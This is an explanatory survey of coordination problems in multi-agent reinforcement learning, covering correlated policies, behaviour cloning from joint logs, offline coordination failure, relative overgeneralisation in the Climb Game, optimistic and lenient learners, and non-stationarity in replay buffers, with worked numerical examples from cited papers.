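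Suppose the mediator chooses with equal probability among three outcomes: both swerve, only driver 1 swerves, or only driver 2 swerves. A driver told to drive on knows that the other will swerve, and gets 7 by obeying and 6 by swerving. A driver told to swerve knows that the other is equally likely to swerve or drive on, and gets an average of (6 + 2)/2 = 4 by obeying and (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 by driving on. Both drivers therefore obey, and each gets (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5 on average. They never crash, whereas under a product policy they would sometimes crash if each sometimes drove on. The mediator can raise each driver's average to 5.25 by choosing "both swerve" with probability 1/2 and each of the other two outcomes with probability 1/4.

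The recommendations must be private. If both drivers see the same coin, they have to play a Nash equilibrium after each result, or one of them would gain by deviating. The drivers' combined payoffs in the three equilibria are 9, 9 and 28/3, so a public coin cannot give them more than 14/3 each on average. Taking turns to swerve gives them 4.5 each.

A designer who controls both drivers does not need correlation, because the designer can make both swerve, a deterministic product policy worth 6 to each. Correlation helps when the drivers choose for themselves, because they cannot commit to swerving, and a driver who is sure that the other will swerve prefers to drive on.

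### The xy game

Wen, Yang and colleagues (2019) argue in *Probabilistic Recursive Reasoning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the product form can fail in an even simpler game. One agent chooses a number x and the other a number y, and their rewards are xy and −xy. They say separate policies cannot solve this game because the agents circle around the equilibrium without reaching it.

The circling is real. Agent 1's reward rises with x at the rate y, and agent 2's reward rises with y at the rate −x. If both agents follow these gradients with a step size η, the new position is

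x′ = x + ηy  and  y′ = y − ηx

The squared distance from the origin, x² + y², grows by a factor of 1 + η² at every step. With infinitely small steps the agents trace a circle, but with η = 0.1 they spiral outwards and are about 64 per cent further from the origin after 100 steps.

The equilibrium is x = 0 and y = 0, because neither agent can gain by changing its action alone. Two separate deterministic policies represent it exactly. Correlating the agents' actions could not improve on it, since each agent can guarantee itself 0 by choosing 0 and the two rewards always sum to 0. The agents fail to converge to this equilibrium even though their policy class contains it.

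Changing the learning rule is enough to fix this, and the two agents can keep their separate policies. Each agent first computes where both would be after an ordinary gradient step, then moves from its present position using the gradient at that predicted point. Each update multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by 1 − η² + η⁴, which is less than 1 for any step size η between 0 and 1. With η = 0.1, the agents are 39 per cent closer to the equilibrium after 100 steps.

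Wen and colleagues' remedy also changes how the agents learn. Each agent trains with a model of how the other would react to its action. When acting, each agent draws from its own policy given the state, so the joint policy is still the product of the two agents' policies.

### Copying a team from its logs

Product policies can also fail to reproduce recorded behaviour. Suppose a log contains many rounds of the XOR game, in which two agents succeed by choosing different actions. Half the rounds are (1,2) and half are (2,1), so every recorded round is a success. *Behaviour cloning* trains each agent to imitate its own recorded actions. As Matsunaga, Lee and colleagues point out in *AlberDICE* (2023), each agent chose each action half the time, so both cloned policies are uniform and the cloned team fails in half its rounds.

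No better fit exists, at least by the usual measure. Let μ be the distribution of joint actions in the log, with μ₁ and μ₂ the action frequencies of the individual agents, and let q₁ × q₂ be the product policy. Making the log as likely as possible under the policy is the same as minimising the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from μ to the policy:

KL(μ ‖ q₁ × q₂) = Σ μ(a₁, a₂) log [ μ(a₁, a₂) / (q₁(a₁) q₂(a₂)) ]

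Multiplying and dividing inside the logarithm by μ₁(a₁) μ₂(a₂) splits this into three parts:

KL(μ ‖ q₁ × q₂) = KL(μ ‖ μ₁ × μ₂) + KL(μ₁ ‖ q₁) + KL(μ₂ ‖ q₂)

The first part does not depend on the policy, and the last two are zero when each agent's policy matches its own action frequencies, so the product of the marginals is the best fit. The first part is the *mutual information* between the agents' actions, which measures how much one agent's action reveals about the other's. In the XOR log, each recorded joint action has probability ½ under μ and ¼ under μ₁ × μ₂, so the remaining gap is log 2, or about 0.69, and more data or a larger network will not reduce it.

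The error from fitting each agent's policy independently grows with the number of agents. *Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Score Decomposition* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2025) considers a log in which n agents either all choose 0 or all choose 1, equally often. The product of the fitted policies gives equal probability to all 2ⁿ joint actions, but only two of them occur in the log. With five agents, the fitted team chooses a recorded joint action with probability 2/32. The n-agent form of the mutual information is (n − 1) log 2.

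With continuous actions, a policy with a single peak fails differently. When it is fitted to two ways of acting, it centres on an action between them. *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (2026) describes such policies as averaging the alternatives into an invalid action.

#### Reversing the divergence

The divergence can also run the other way, from the policy to the data:

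KL(q ‖ μ) = Σ q(a₁, a₂) log [ q(a₁, a₂) / μ(a₁, a₂) ]

The reverse divergence is infinite if the policy gives any probability to a joint action that the log does not contain. In the XOR game, only two product policies avoid both failing joint actions. Each is deterministic, always plays one of the recorded solutions, and has a divergence of log(1/½) = log 2. The best fit in the forward direction also has a divergence of log 2, but it fails half the time, while the reverse fit always succeeds.

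The reverse direction helps only if the comparison is with the joint distribution. If each agent's policy is compared with that agent's own logged actions, two uniform policies incur no penalty but still produce mismatches. Qiao and colleagues tested this in a game where two agents choose numbers between −1 and 1 and receive their product as a reward. The log contained a million joint actions, clustered around (0.8, 0.8) and (−0.8, −0.8). Agents that each stayed close to their own logged actions scored 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1, so about half the runs must have ended with opposite signs and a reward of −1. Adding a centralised critic did not change this. A learner that treated the pair as one agent scored 1 every time.

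Their method also scored 1. It models the log one agent at a time, with each agent's recorded action depending on the actions of the agents before it, and uses that model to steer training. The trained agents still act independently. On a set of small navigation and pursuit tasks, with scores scaled so that random play gets 0 and an expert 100, the method averaged 126.7, against 87.3 for the best earlier method. Qiao and colleagues took most of the other methods' scores from earlier papers instead of rerunning the methods, so differences in set-up may account for some of the gap.

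AlberDICE achieves a similar result by optimising the agents one at a time. Each agent finds its best policy against the others' current policies and is penalised for joint behaviour that is rare in the log. The penalty uses the probability of the other agents' actions given the agent's own, so it preserves the recorded correlation. Qiao and colleagues therefore seem to be mistaken in listing AlberDICE among the methods that assume the recorded agents acted independently.

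Agents that settle on one solution cannot reproduce the whole variety of a group's behaviour. In *Multi-Agent Interactions Modeling with Correlated Policies*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020) make each agent's policy depend on the other agents' actions, which the agent estimates with a model of them. They report closer imitation than earlier methods achieved. In the XOR game, though, each agent would have to guess the other's action with a private random draw and choose the opposite. Because the guesses are independent, the agents would still choose the same action half the time unless they shared a random seed.

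### Learning from partners who no longer exist

Learning from logs can make a team fail even when a product policy would solve the task. *Coordination Failure in Cooperative Offline MARL* (Tilbury, Formanek and colleagues, 2024) studies *offline* learning, in which agents improve their policies from a fixed log with rewards and never act in the environment. Many such methods update each agent towards its best reply to the partner actions in the log. Matsunaga and colleagues illustrate the problem with a log of three XOR rounds, in which (1,1) failed and (1,2) and (2,1) succeeded. Each agent's partner took action 1 in two of the three rounds, so each agent's best reply is action 2. When both switch to it, the team plays (2,2), which fails and does not appear in the log.

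Tilbury and colleagues used the formula xy again, this time as a reward that both agents share. The best policies are simple, with both agents choosing large positive numbers or both choosing large negative ones. The correct update for x follows the partner's current y. When MADDPG is trained on a log, its update for x instead follows the average y in the log, and its update for y follows the average x.

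In the experiment, the log was spread evenly over the square from −1 to 1, but by chance its averages were −0.02 for x and 0.04 for y, so every update raised x and lowered y. The agents ended up with opposite signs and a negative reward from all three starting points, even though the log covered the whole square. When the agents trained online with a replay buffer, larger buffers led to longer detours, but fresh data eventually brought the agents to a good solution.

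A second game, Twin Peaks, has the reward −(x² + y²) − 4x²y² + 5xy. Its maxima lie at x = y = ±0.61, where the reward is 0.56. Tilbury and colleagues derive the point where best-reply learning settles, which for x is

x* = 5ȳ / (2 + 8(ȳ² + σ²))

Here ȳ is the average y in the log and σ² its variance. A log centred on zero leads to x = y = 0 and a reward of 0, however large or varied it is. If the log is centred exactly on a maximum, more varied data makes the result worse. With a variance of 1, the agents stop at 0.24, where the reward is about 0.15.

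These failures come from the learning rule. Tilbury and colleagues reduced them by sampling recorded joint actions more often when they were close to the agents' current behaviour. The agents then found the Twin Peaks maximum with every log tested. The researchers also report gains on a simulated running robot whose joints are controlled by two agents, but say that "close" is hard to define when there are many actions.

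Hedman, Tessera and colleagues (2026), in *CODA*, went further and generated new data to suit the current policies. They trained a diffusion model, which turns noise into samples, on the recorded joint behaviour and steered it towards what the agents would now do. Agents trained on this data solved both the xy game and Twin Peaks, while agents trained on plain copies of the log did not. The benefits were mixed on the running robot. Hedman and colleagues describe the gains as strongest on two of the four logs, but on one of those, recorded from good policies, all three methods scored about 7,200 and differed by no more than the noise. On the two weaker logs, the steered generator did no better than an unsteered one. They suggest that these logs contain too little behaviour resembling that of an improved team.

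### Rewards for being unpredictable

Many learning algorithms add a bonus for randomness to the reward so that the policy keeps exploring. The bonus is α times the *entropy* of the policy, a measure of its unpredictability, where α sets the weight. Tilbury and colleagues note that this gives the objective of multi-agent soft actor-critic, a widely used method. In the XOR game, the bonus changes which joint policies are best:

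- a shared coin that picks between the two solutions scores 1 + α log 2;
- a fixed solution scores 1;
- two separate fair coins score 0.5 + 2α log 2.

The separate coins have twice the entropy of the shared one, because coordinating the agents with a shared coin reduces their joint entropy by the mutual information between their actions, log 2. Separate coins score higher than a fixed solution when α exceeds 1/(4 log 2), or about 0.36. For α below 0.5, the best product policy lies between these two, with one agent leaning towards action 1 and the other equally strongly towards action 2.

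| α | Shared coin | Fixed solution | Separate fair coins | Best product policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.07 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 1.28 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| 0.6 | 1.42 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

At α = 0.4, the agents in the best product policy choose their preferred actions with probability 0.855 and fail about a quarter of the time. The best unrestricted joint policy would also fail sometimes because of the bonus, but only about 8 per cent of the time. From α = 0.5 upwards, each agent in the best product policy chooses between its two actions with equal probability, and the team fails half the time. If the designer shrinks α towards zero during training, the loss is temporary, because the best product policy moves smoothly towards a fixed solution that earns the full reward of 1.

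## A game in which a mismatch is costly

Separate policies can also miss the best solution in a cooperative game with no opponent and no bonus for randomness. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduced the standard example, the *Climb Game*. Two agents each choose one of three actions without observing anything, and both receive the reward shown in the table, which follows the layout in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

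| | Agent 1: action 1 | Agent 1: action 2 | Agent 1: action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 2: action 1** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 2: action 2** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 2: action 3** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

If both agents always take action 1, they earn 11 every time. This is a deterministic product policy, so the policy class contains the best solution. Learners seldom find it, however. In *Hysteretic Q-Learning*, Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat ran 3,000 trials of 7,500 rounds with ordinary independent learners. Each learner kept one value per action, moved it slightly towards each reward the action brought, and increasingly chose the action with the highest value. Only 12.1 per cent of the trials ended on the best pair of actions.

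### Why the best action scores badly

Untrained agents choose actions more or less at random. Agent 1's action 1 earns an average of (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.33 against a partner who takes each action with probability ⅓. The same calculation gives the averages for the other actions.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | −6.33 | −7.67 | 3.67 |
| **Agent 2** | −6.33 | −5.67 | 1.67 |

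At the start, action 3 has the highest average reward for both agents, so the policy gradient moves them towards it. Suppose each policy has one adjustable score per action and sets the probabilities in proportion to the exponentials of the scores. The gradient for a score is the action's probability multiplied by the amount by which its average reward exceeds the team's, which is initially −3.44. The gradients for actions 1, 2 and 3 are −0.96, −1.41 and 2.37 for agent 1, and −0.96, −0.74 and 1.70 for agent 2. After one update with step size 1, agent 1 takes action 3 with probability 0.94 and agent 2 with probability 0.86. The probability that both take action 1 falls from 0.11 to 0.002.

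This is *relative overgeneralisation*, also called action shadowing, in which agents prefer a safe action because the better one scores badly when averaged over partners who do not yet cooperate. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, note that it needs at least three actions per agent. With two actions each, suppose the matching pairs pay A and B, with A the larger, and the mismatches pay c and d. Against a random partner, agent 1 prefers the worse pair's action if B + d > A + c, and agent 2 does if B + c > A + d. Adding the two inequalities gives B > A, a contradiction, so the agents cannot both prefer the worse pair's action when each faces a random partner. Two-action games can still trap agents that start out leaning towards the worse pair's action, as in the example of Sinha and colleagues.

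In the Climb Game, the penalty for pairing action 1 with action 2 makes the agents take action 1 less often. If the partner mixes only actions 1 and 3, and takes action 1 with probability p, then action 1 earns 11p on average and action 3 earns 5(1 − p), so action 1 is better whenever p exceeds 5/16. A uniformly random partner takes action 1 more often than that, but it also takes action 2 a third of the time, and action 1 then earns −30. If the agents gave up action 2 first, they could learn the best pair. But the gradient lowers the probabilities of actions 1 and 2 together, and after the single update above, agent 1 takes action 1 only 3 per cent of the time and agent 2 only 6 per cent.

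### The slow climb from 5 to 7

The game has two deterministic equilibria, the pair worth 11 and the pair worth 7, in which both agents take action 2. The pair worth 5 is not an equilibrium, because agent 2 can raise the reward to 6 by switching to action 2. Agent 1 can then raise it to 7 by also switching to action 2. At that point neither agent can gain by switching alone, and a lone switch to action 1 brings a penalty of 30.

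Claus and Boutilier's learners followed this path. They first settled on the pair worth 5, then agent 2 changed its action, and agent 1 changed its action in response. Their convergence theorem guarantees that learners reach an equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one, if they keep trying every action but explore less and less.

Each step along the path raises the payoff by only 1, and exploration by the partner can easily cancel that gain. Suppose agent 1 mostly takes action 3 but tries actions 1 and 2 with probability x each. Agent 2's expected payoff is then 6 − 35x from action 2 and 5 − 10x from action 3, so switching to action 2 is better only if x is below 4 per cent. For agent 1's later switch, the limit is 2.7 per cent. Learners can therefore move on only if they explore little, but then they rarely try the better action.

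Policy gradients have a similar difficulty, because an action that an agent rarely takes has a small gradient. Suppose agent 1 always takes action 3, while agent 2 takes action 2 1% of the time and action 3 otherwise. With a step size of 0.01, agent 2 needs about 5,400 updates before it takes action 2 half the time.

Runs can therefore end at different points on the path. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics* reports that separate actors settled on the pair worth 5 in tests with 50 runs per method. In *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), agents played 25 rounds in a row. MAPPO, which trains separate actors with a centralised value estimate, scored a total of 175, or 7 per round. HATRPO, which updates the agents one after another, scored 150, or 6 per round.

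### One learner for both agents

A single learner that chooses for both agents compares nine joint actions. It learns a separate value for the pair worth 11, without averaging over a partner's choices. In the 50-run comparison, a centralised controller found this pair in every run.

This remedy becomes impractical as the team grows. *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) extends the game to n agents, who earn n if all take the best action, 0 if only some do, and n/2 if none do. The joint learner had too many joint actions to learn their correct values in the available training time. The game also becomes harder for separate learners, because a safe action played with random partners earns 2ⁿ⁻² times as much on average as the best one, or 16 times as much with six agents.

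Knowing the joint values is not enough if the agents still choose separately. Claus and Boutilier also tested agents that saw each other's actions and learned a value for every pair. Each agent chose by averaging those values over its partner's past behaviour, which again gave action 1 the same low score, so these agents did little better than independent learners. For the same reason, neither a centralised critic nor COMA's counterfactual baseline solves this problem.

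### Giving less weight to bad outcomes

Several remedies change how an agent learns from a disappointing reward, since the cause may have been its partner. Let Q(a) be an agent's value for action a, and r the reward it has just received. The update is:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a)) if r ≥ Q(a)

Q(a) ← Q(a) + β(r − Q(a)) if r < Q(a)

Ordinary learning uses the same step size, α, whether a value rises or falls. A fully *optimistic* learner sets β, the step size for decreases, to 0, so its values never fall. Lauer and Riedmiller introduced this rule in 2000 as distributed Q-learning. Matignon and colleagues' *hysteretic* learning sets β between 0 and α, so values fall more slowly than they rise.

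Suppose action 1 has a value of 0 and brings first 11 and then −30, with α = 0.1. An ordinary learner ends at −2.01, a hysteretic learner with β = 0.01 at 0.79, and an optimistic learner at 1.1. If the partner keeps choosing at random, agent 1's values settle around these levels:

| Agent 1's action | Ordinary | Hysteretic (β = α/10) | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6.33 | 6.67 | 11 |
| 2 | −7.67 | 3.33 | 7 |
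| 3 | 3.67 | 5.42 | 6 |

Both changes rank action 1 highest for both agents. In trials by Matignon and colleagues, optimistic learners found the best pair of actions 95.8 per cent of the time and hysteretic learners 99.5 per cent.

Optimism does not help agents choose between equally good solutions. In Claus and Boutilier's Penalty game, two agents earn 10 if both take action 1 or both take action 3, but receive a penalty, here −100, if one takes action 1 and the other takes action 3. Optimistic learners value both actions at 10, so they have no reason to pick the same one, and they succeeded in only 50.6 per cent of trials. Hysteretic learners succeeded in 99.8 per cent, because the penalties still lowered their action values slightly. Wei and Luke tested a version of the optimistic learner that changes its choice only when another action's value becomes higher. With this rule, both agents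 stay with the first good pair they find, and they succeeded in all 10,000 runs.

### Noisy rewards and lenient learning

An independent learner receives only the reward, so it cannot tell whether a high or low reward came from its partner's action or from chance. Wei and Luke tested two noisy versions of the Climb Game, in which every pair of actions has the same average reward as in the original. In the partly noisy version, the pair whose reward was 7 gives either 14 or 0, with equal probability. An optimistic learner remembers the 14 and values action 2 above action 1, whose best reward is 11. In the fully noisy version, all nine pairs give one of two rewards. The best pair gives 10 or 12, so action 2 still has the highest possible reward.

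Wei and Luke's own method, *lenient* learning, starts out optimistic and gradually becomes ordinary. Each action has a temperature T, which starts at 50 and falls by 0.5 per cent every time the agent takes the action. The learner always accepts a reward that is at least as high as the current value, and accepts a lower one with probability

1 − exp(−1/(θT))

where θ sets how long the leniency lasts. With θ = 1, the learner accepts 2 per cent of low rewards at the start and 39 per cent once the temperature reaches 2, after about 640 uses of the action. By the time it takes most low rewards into account, its partner has usually learned to cooperate.

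The table shows how many of 10,000 runs ended on the best pair.

| Learner | Climb Game | Partly noisy | Fully noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,661 | 1,820 | 1,763 |
| Optimistic | 10,000 | 2,821 | 3,874 |
| Hysteretic | 10,000 | 7,454 | 2,558 |
| Lenient | 9,999 | 9,930 | 9,016 |

Wei and Luke tuned each method separately for each game, so the table compares the methods near their best. The lenient learner's best θ was ten million without noise, 1,000 with partial noise and 10 with full noise. In noisier games the agents had to start counting low rewards sooner, so a designer who does not know how noisy a task is cannot set θ in advance.

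The agents can also lose the best pair after finding it. In one fully noisy run, both agents valued action 1 most highly after about 2,000 rounds, but one agent's exploration then lowered the other's value for it, and both ended on action 3. Wei and Luke make the agents stop exploring once their average temperature drops below 2. They added this cut-off to avoid numerical overflow, then found that it also made such losses rarer.

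Both learners need to be lenient. When Wei and Luke paired a lenient learner with an ordinary one in the noise-free game, the two found the best pair of actions in only 27 of 10,000 runs, though this was with the ordinary learner at default settings. A lenient learner with an optimistic partner succeeded in 9,933 runs.

### Optimistic policy gradients

Zhao and colleagues applied optimism to policy gradient methods. Their method, OptiMAPPO, changes MAPPO by setting negative advantages to zero. An action that turns out worse than expected then loses probability only when other actions gain it.

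At the random start of the Climb Game, action 1's average advantage for agent 1 is −2.89 and action 3's is 7.11. Setting negative advantages to zero before averaging changes these to 5.96 and 7.11, which greatly reduces action 3's lead. The effect grows as the team improves. If the team's average reward reaches 5, only the pairs worth 11, 7 and 6 still have positive advantages, of 6, 2 and 1, so the best pair has the strongest influence on learning as long as the agents still try it sometimes.

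OptiMAPPO earned the maximum of 275 over 25 rounds. Two methods that add other kinds of exploration stayed at 175, so trying more actions was not enough while the agents still learned from the penalties. In a version of the box-pushing task that penalises a robot for pushing alone, OptiMAPPO reached the best return of 1.6 and MAPPO scored 0.

OptiMAPPO also did better than strong alternatives on 13 of 19 tasks, including simulated robots in which different agents control different joints and a two-player cooking game, and matched them on the others. Zhao and colleagues suggest that relative overgeneralisation explains the gains, but these tasks do not isolate it from other difficulties. On the simulated robots, OptiMAPPO learned more slowly at first because it discards the information in negative advantages.

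Optimism was less successful in hysteretic learners that used neural networks. In the cooking game, the most optimistic of them had the highest value estimates and the worst results. Q-learning bases each estimate on its highest estimates of later values, so overestimates accumulate, and optimism makes this worse. OptiMAPPO avoids the problem by estimating advantages from the current policies' behaviour. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that noisy rewards can still mislead it. They propose shrinking negative advantages instead of removing them, but do not test this on noisy rewards.

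Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, derive optimism from the theory of risk. They replace the average reward with

(1/λ) log E[ exp(λr) ]

where a larger λ gives good outcomes more weight, and a λ close to zero gives back the ordinary average. They show that this equals the best expected reward the agents could get by shifting their action probabilities, minus a charge for the shift, measured by its KL divergence from the current policy. Against a random partner in the Climb Game, λ = 0.2 gives agent 1's three actions the values 6.03, 2.61 and 4.26, so action 1 comes first.

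Zhang and colleagues tested the rule with exact values on a grid where two agents had to meet at one point and received a penalty of 10 if one of them strayed. Ordinary learners mostly stayed at a safer point with a lower reward, while optimistic learners mostly went to the best point. In a second task, two agents learned from samples to balance a ball on a table. The best optimistic setting scored 169.2, against 167.9 for hysteretic and 167.1 for ordinary learning. The standard deviations over ten runs were between 1.6 and 4.1, so these differences are weak evidence that the new rule is better.

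In theory, the risk-seeking rule is optimistic only about the agents' choices. But the version that learns from samples averages exp(λr) over all the rewards it receives, so it also favours noisy rewards. In the fully noisy Climb Game with λ = 0.5, the action pair with rewards of 14 or 0 scores 12.6, while the best pair, with rewards of 10 or 12, scores 11.2.

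## Agents that learn separately while the others change

In the Climb Game, the value of an agent's action depends on how often its partner cooperates, and the partner's policy changes during training. An agent may therefore have to unlearn something that was true a few hundred rounds earlier. Researchers call this *non-stationarity* and often blame it when independent learners fail. But independent learning has worked better than this explanation suggests, and there are convergence proofs for teams that share a reward and see the state.

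### The environment one agent faces

Suppose every agent sees the state s. The task has fixed transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ) and a fixed reward r(s, a₁, …, aₙ). An independent learner i keeps track only of its own action aᵢ, so it faces averages over what the others do:

Pᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

rᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) r(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

The sums run over all combinations a₋ᵢ of the other agents' actions, and π₋ᵢ is the product of their policies. When the other agents learn, π₋ᵢ changes and so do Pᵢ and rᵢ, which makes the environment non-stationary for agent i.

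In the box-pushing task, each robot's move works with probability 0.9. The large box moves on 8.1 per cent of robot 1's pushes if robot 2 pushes 10 per cent of the time, and on 72.9 per cent if robot 2 pushes 90 per cent of the time. In the XOR game, the value of action 2 to agent 1 equals the probability that agent 2 takes action 1. If that probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the value of action 2 falls with it, and the value of action 1 rises from 0.1 to 0.9.

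If a partner acts randomly but its policy never changes, Pᵢ and rᵢ stay fixed, and agent i has an ordinary single-agent problem.

When agents see only their own observations, a partner's memory also becomes a hidden part of agent i's environment, because the partner acts on a history that agent i cannot see. This remains true after the partner has stopped learning.

### The assumption that fails

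*Q-learning* keeps a value Q(s, a) for every state and action and updates it after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the next actions a′. Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that these values converge to the optimal ones if the numbers of states and actions are finite, the rewards are bounded, the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and the step size α shrinks at a suitable rate. The proof also assumes a Markov decision process, in which the reward and next state that follow action a in state s have the same probabilities every time, and this assumption fails when the agent's partners are also learning.

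In the proof that Q-learning converges, each update is a noisy step towards a target. The rule that computes the target from the current values multiplies the distance between any two sets of values by at most γ, which is less than 1, so it has exactly one fixed point, the optimal values. Shrinking step sizes average out the noise. When a partner changes its policy, the rule changes too, and its fixed point moves.

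Shrinking step sizes then make an agent slow to adapt. With a step size of 1/n on the nth try, an action's estimated value is the plain average of all its rewards. Suppose agent 1 has taken action 2 in the XOR game 1,000 times while it was worth 0.9, and its value then drops to 0.1. Agent 1 needs about 7,000 more tries before its estimate falls to 0.2. With a constant step size of 0.1 it needs only about 20, but the estimate keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 0.07.

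Competing agents may never stop changing their policies. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of repeated rock-paper-scissors. If one player favours paper, the opponent learns to play scissors, the first player then learns to play rock, and so on.

### Hunters that sense their partners

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tan, 1993) compared independent Q-learners with cooperating ones on a grid where hunters chase randomly moving prey. Each hunter saw the nearest prey within a limited field of vision and could move one cell in any of four directions. It received a reward for a capture and a penalty for every other move. Tan measured how many steps the hunters needed to catch a prey.

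In the tasks where a single hunter could catch the prey, pairs of hunters learned faster if they used one common policy, periodically averaged their policies or exchanged records of successful hunts. Independent hunters eventually performed just as well. Sharing observations helped hunters with a wide field of vision but slowed the training of short-sighted ones, because a short-sighted hunter lost the prey before its partner could learn to catch up.

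In the joint tasks, two hunters had to be in the prey's cell or next to it to catch it. With two prey on the grid, each independent hunter tended to head straight for a prey, which failed whenever the two chased different ones, and their results kept fluctuating. Tan then let each hunter sense its partner's position. These hunters had far more situations to learn about, so they started more slowly, but they soon overtook the independent ones. Hunters that also shared their sightings started slowest but had the best results by the end. Sensing the partner helped even with a single prey, which Tan took as a sign that the hunters had learned to herd it.

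Tan's results are weak evidence about non-stationarity, since the hunters that sensed their partners were still separate Q-learners, each with a partner whose behaviour kept changing. They did better because they could tell whether the partner was near enough to help, and they needed that information when acting as well as in training.

*Embodiment-Induced Coordination Regimes in Tabular Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Atif, Haji and colleagues, 2026) compared independent with centralised Q-learning in a similar world, a predator-prey grid where the agents had limited speed and stamina. Centralised learning had no consistent advantage and often did worse.

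### Old experience in the replay buffer

Tan's hunters kept their values in tables and could gradually follow a partner's changes. This is harder for deep Q-networks because they train on past experience stored in a replay buffer. Suppose the buffer holds 1,000 XOR rounds in which agent 1 took action 2 while its partner took action 1 with probability 0.9. About 900 of those rounds gave a reward of 1. However often agent 1 trains on them, it will value action 2 at about 0.9, even if the partner has since changed its policy and the action is now worth 0.1.

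Early deep multi-agent systems avoided the problem by keeping only recent steps in the replay buffer or by not using replay. *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also describes a buffer from which all agents draw the same stretch of experience together. *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues, 2017) proposed two ways to keep using old data.

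The first is *importance weighting*. The buffer records how probable the others' actions were at the time, and each stored step then counts in training with the weight

w = π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) now / π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) then

In the XOR example, a round in which the partner took action 1 gets the weight 0.1/0.9 = 1/9, and a round in which it took action 2 gets 0.9/0.1 = 9. The weighted average reward for action 2 is 0.9 × 1/9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 × 0 = 0.1, which is correct.

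Importance weights make the estimates noisier. Out of every 100 stored rounds, the 10 with weight 9 carry 90 per cent of the total weight, so the 100 rounds are only about as informative as 12 fresh ones. With several partners, the ratios are multiplied together, which adds to the noise. Foerster and colleagues therefore limited the weights to between 0.01 and 2, which brings back some of the error that the weights correct. In the XOR example, a limit of 2 gives an estimate of 0.33 instead of 0.1. The weights are also only approximate when agents cannot see the state, because the others' hidden histories also depend on their past policies.

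The second method adds a *fingerprint* to each observation, consisting of the number of training iterations so far and the current exploration rate. The network can then learn that action 2 was worth 0.9 early in training and 0.1 later, instead of averaging the two. The fingerprint only has to identify the stage of training that a stored step comes from, and does not describe the partners' policies.

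Foerster and colleagues tested both methods in StarCraft battles of three marines against three and five against five. Each agent controlled one marine and saw only the area around it. The game's built-in AI controlled the enemy. The reward was the damage done to the enemy, plus the team's remaining health at the end. Training lasted 2,500 episodes, and the exploration rate fell from 1 to 0.02 over the first 1,500.

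Agents without replay did worst everywhere, so even stale data was better than none. With a network that had no memory, the weights did slightly better than ordinary replay and the fingerprints did much better. Papoudakis and colleagues credit the weights with significantly better performance, but the fingerprints produced most of the gain, and combining the two methods gave no further improvement.

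With a recurrent network, which remembers earlier observations, neither method helped in the smaller battle, but fingerprints still helped in the larger one. Such a network can partly infer the stage of training from those observations. If its teammates move at random, for instance, the episode probably comes from early in training. Foerster and colleagues confirmed this by predicting the exploration rate fairly accurately from the network's internal state.

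### Partners from another training run

Agents that learn side by side can also adapt too closely to each other. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, measured this by training the same pair of independent learners several times with different random seeds. They then paired player 1 from each run with player 2 from every run and averaged the two players' combined reward over 100 episodes. The proportional loss from playing with a stranger is

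(D − O) / D

where D is the average for partners from the same run and O the average for partners from different runs. Lanctot and colleagues call the effect *joint-policy correlation*.

The agents moved around a small world, and each saw only the area near it. In laser tag, they scored a point each time they hit another player twice with a beam. In the gathering game they collected apples, and in the pathfinding game both scored when both had reached their destinations. The table gives the average combined rewards and the losses calculated from them. The last column shows the loss with a remedy that Lanctot and colleagues propose.

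| Game and map | Same run | Different runs | Loss | Loss with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% | 5.6% |
| Laser tag, small3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 60.7% | 13.1% |
| Laser tag, small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% | 15.1% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Pathfinding | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% | none |

For small3, Lanctot and colleagues report losses of 62.5 and 8.2 per cent, which do not match their own averages, but the pattern is clear either way. Losses in laser tag grew with the size of the map, as each agent saw a smaller part of it. Losses were close to zero in the other two games, presumably because the players did not need to coordinate.

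In the XOR game, where two agents are rewarded for choosing different actions, agents that have learned perfectly can still fail with partners from other runs. Some runs end with agent 1 taking action 1 and agent 2 taking action 2, and the others end the opposite way round. Every pair trained together earns 1. If both outcomes are equally common, pairs from different runs choose the same action half the time, and their average reward falls by 50 per cent. The random seed acts like a coin flip shared by the two agents during training, so their policies are correlated across runs even though each run produces a product policy.

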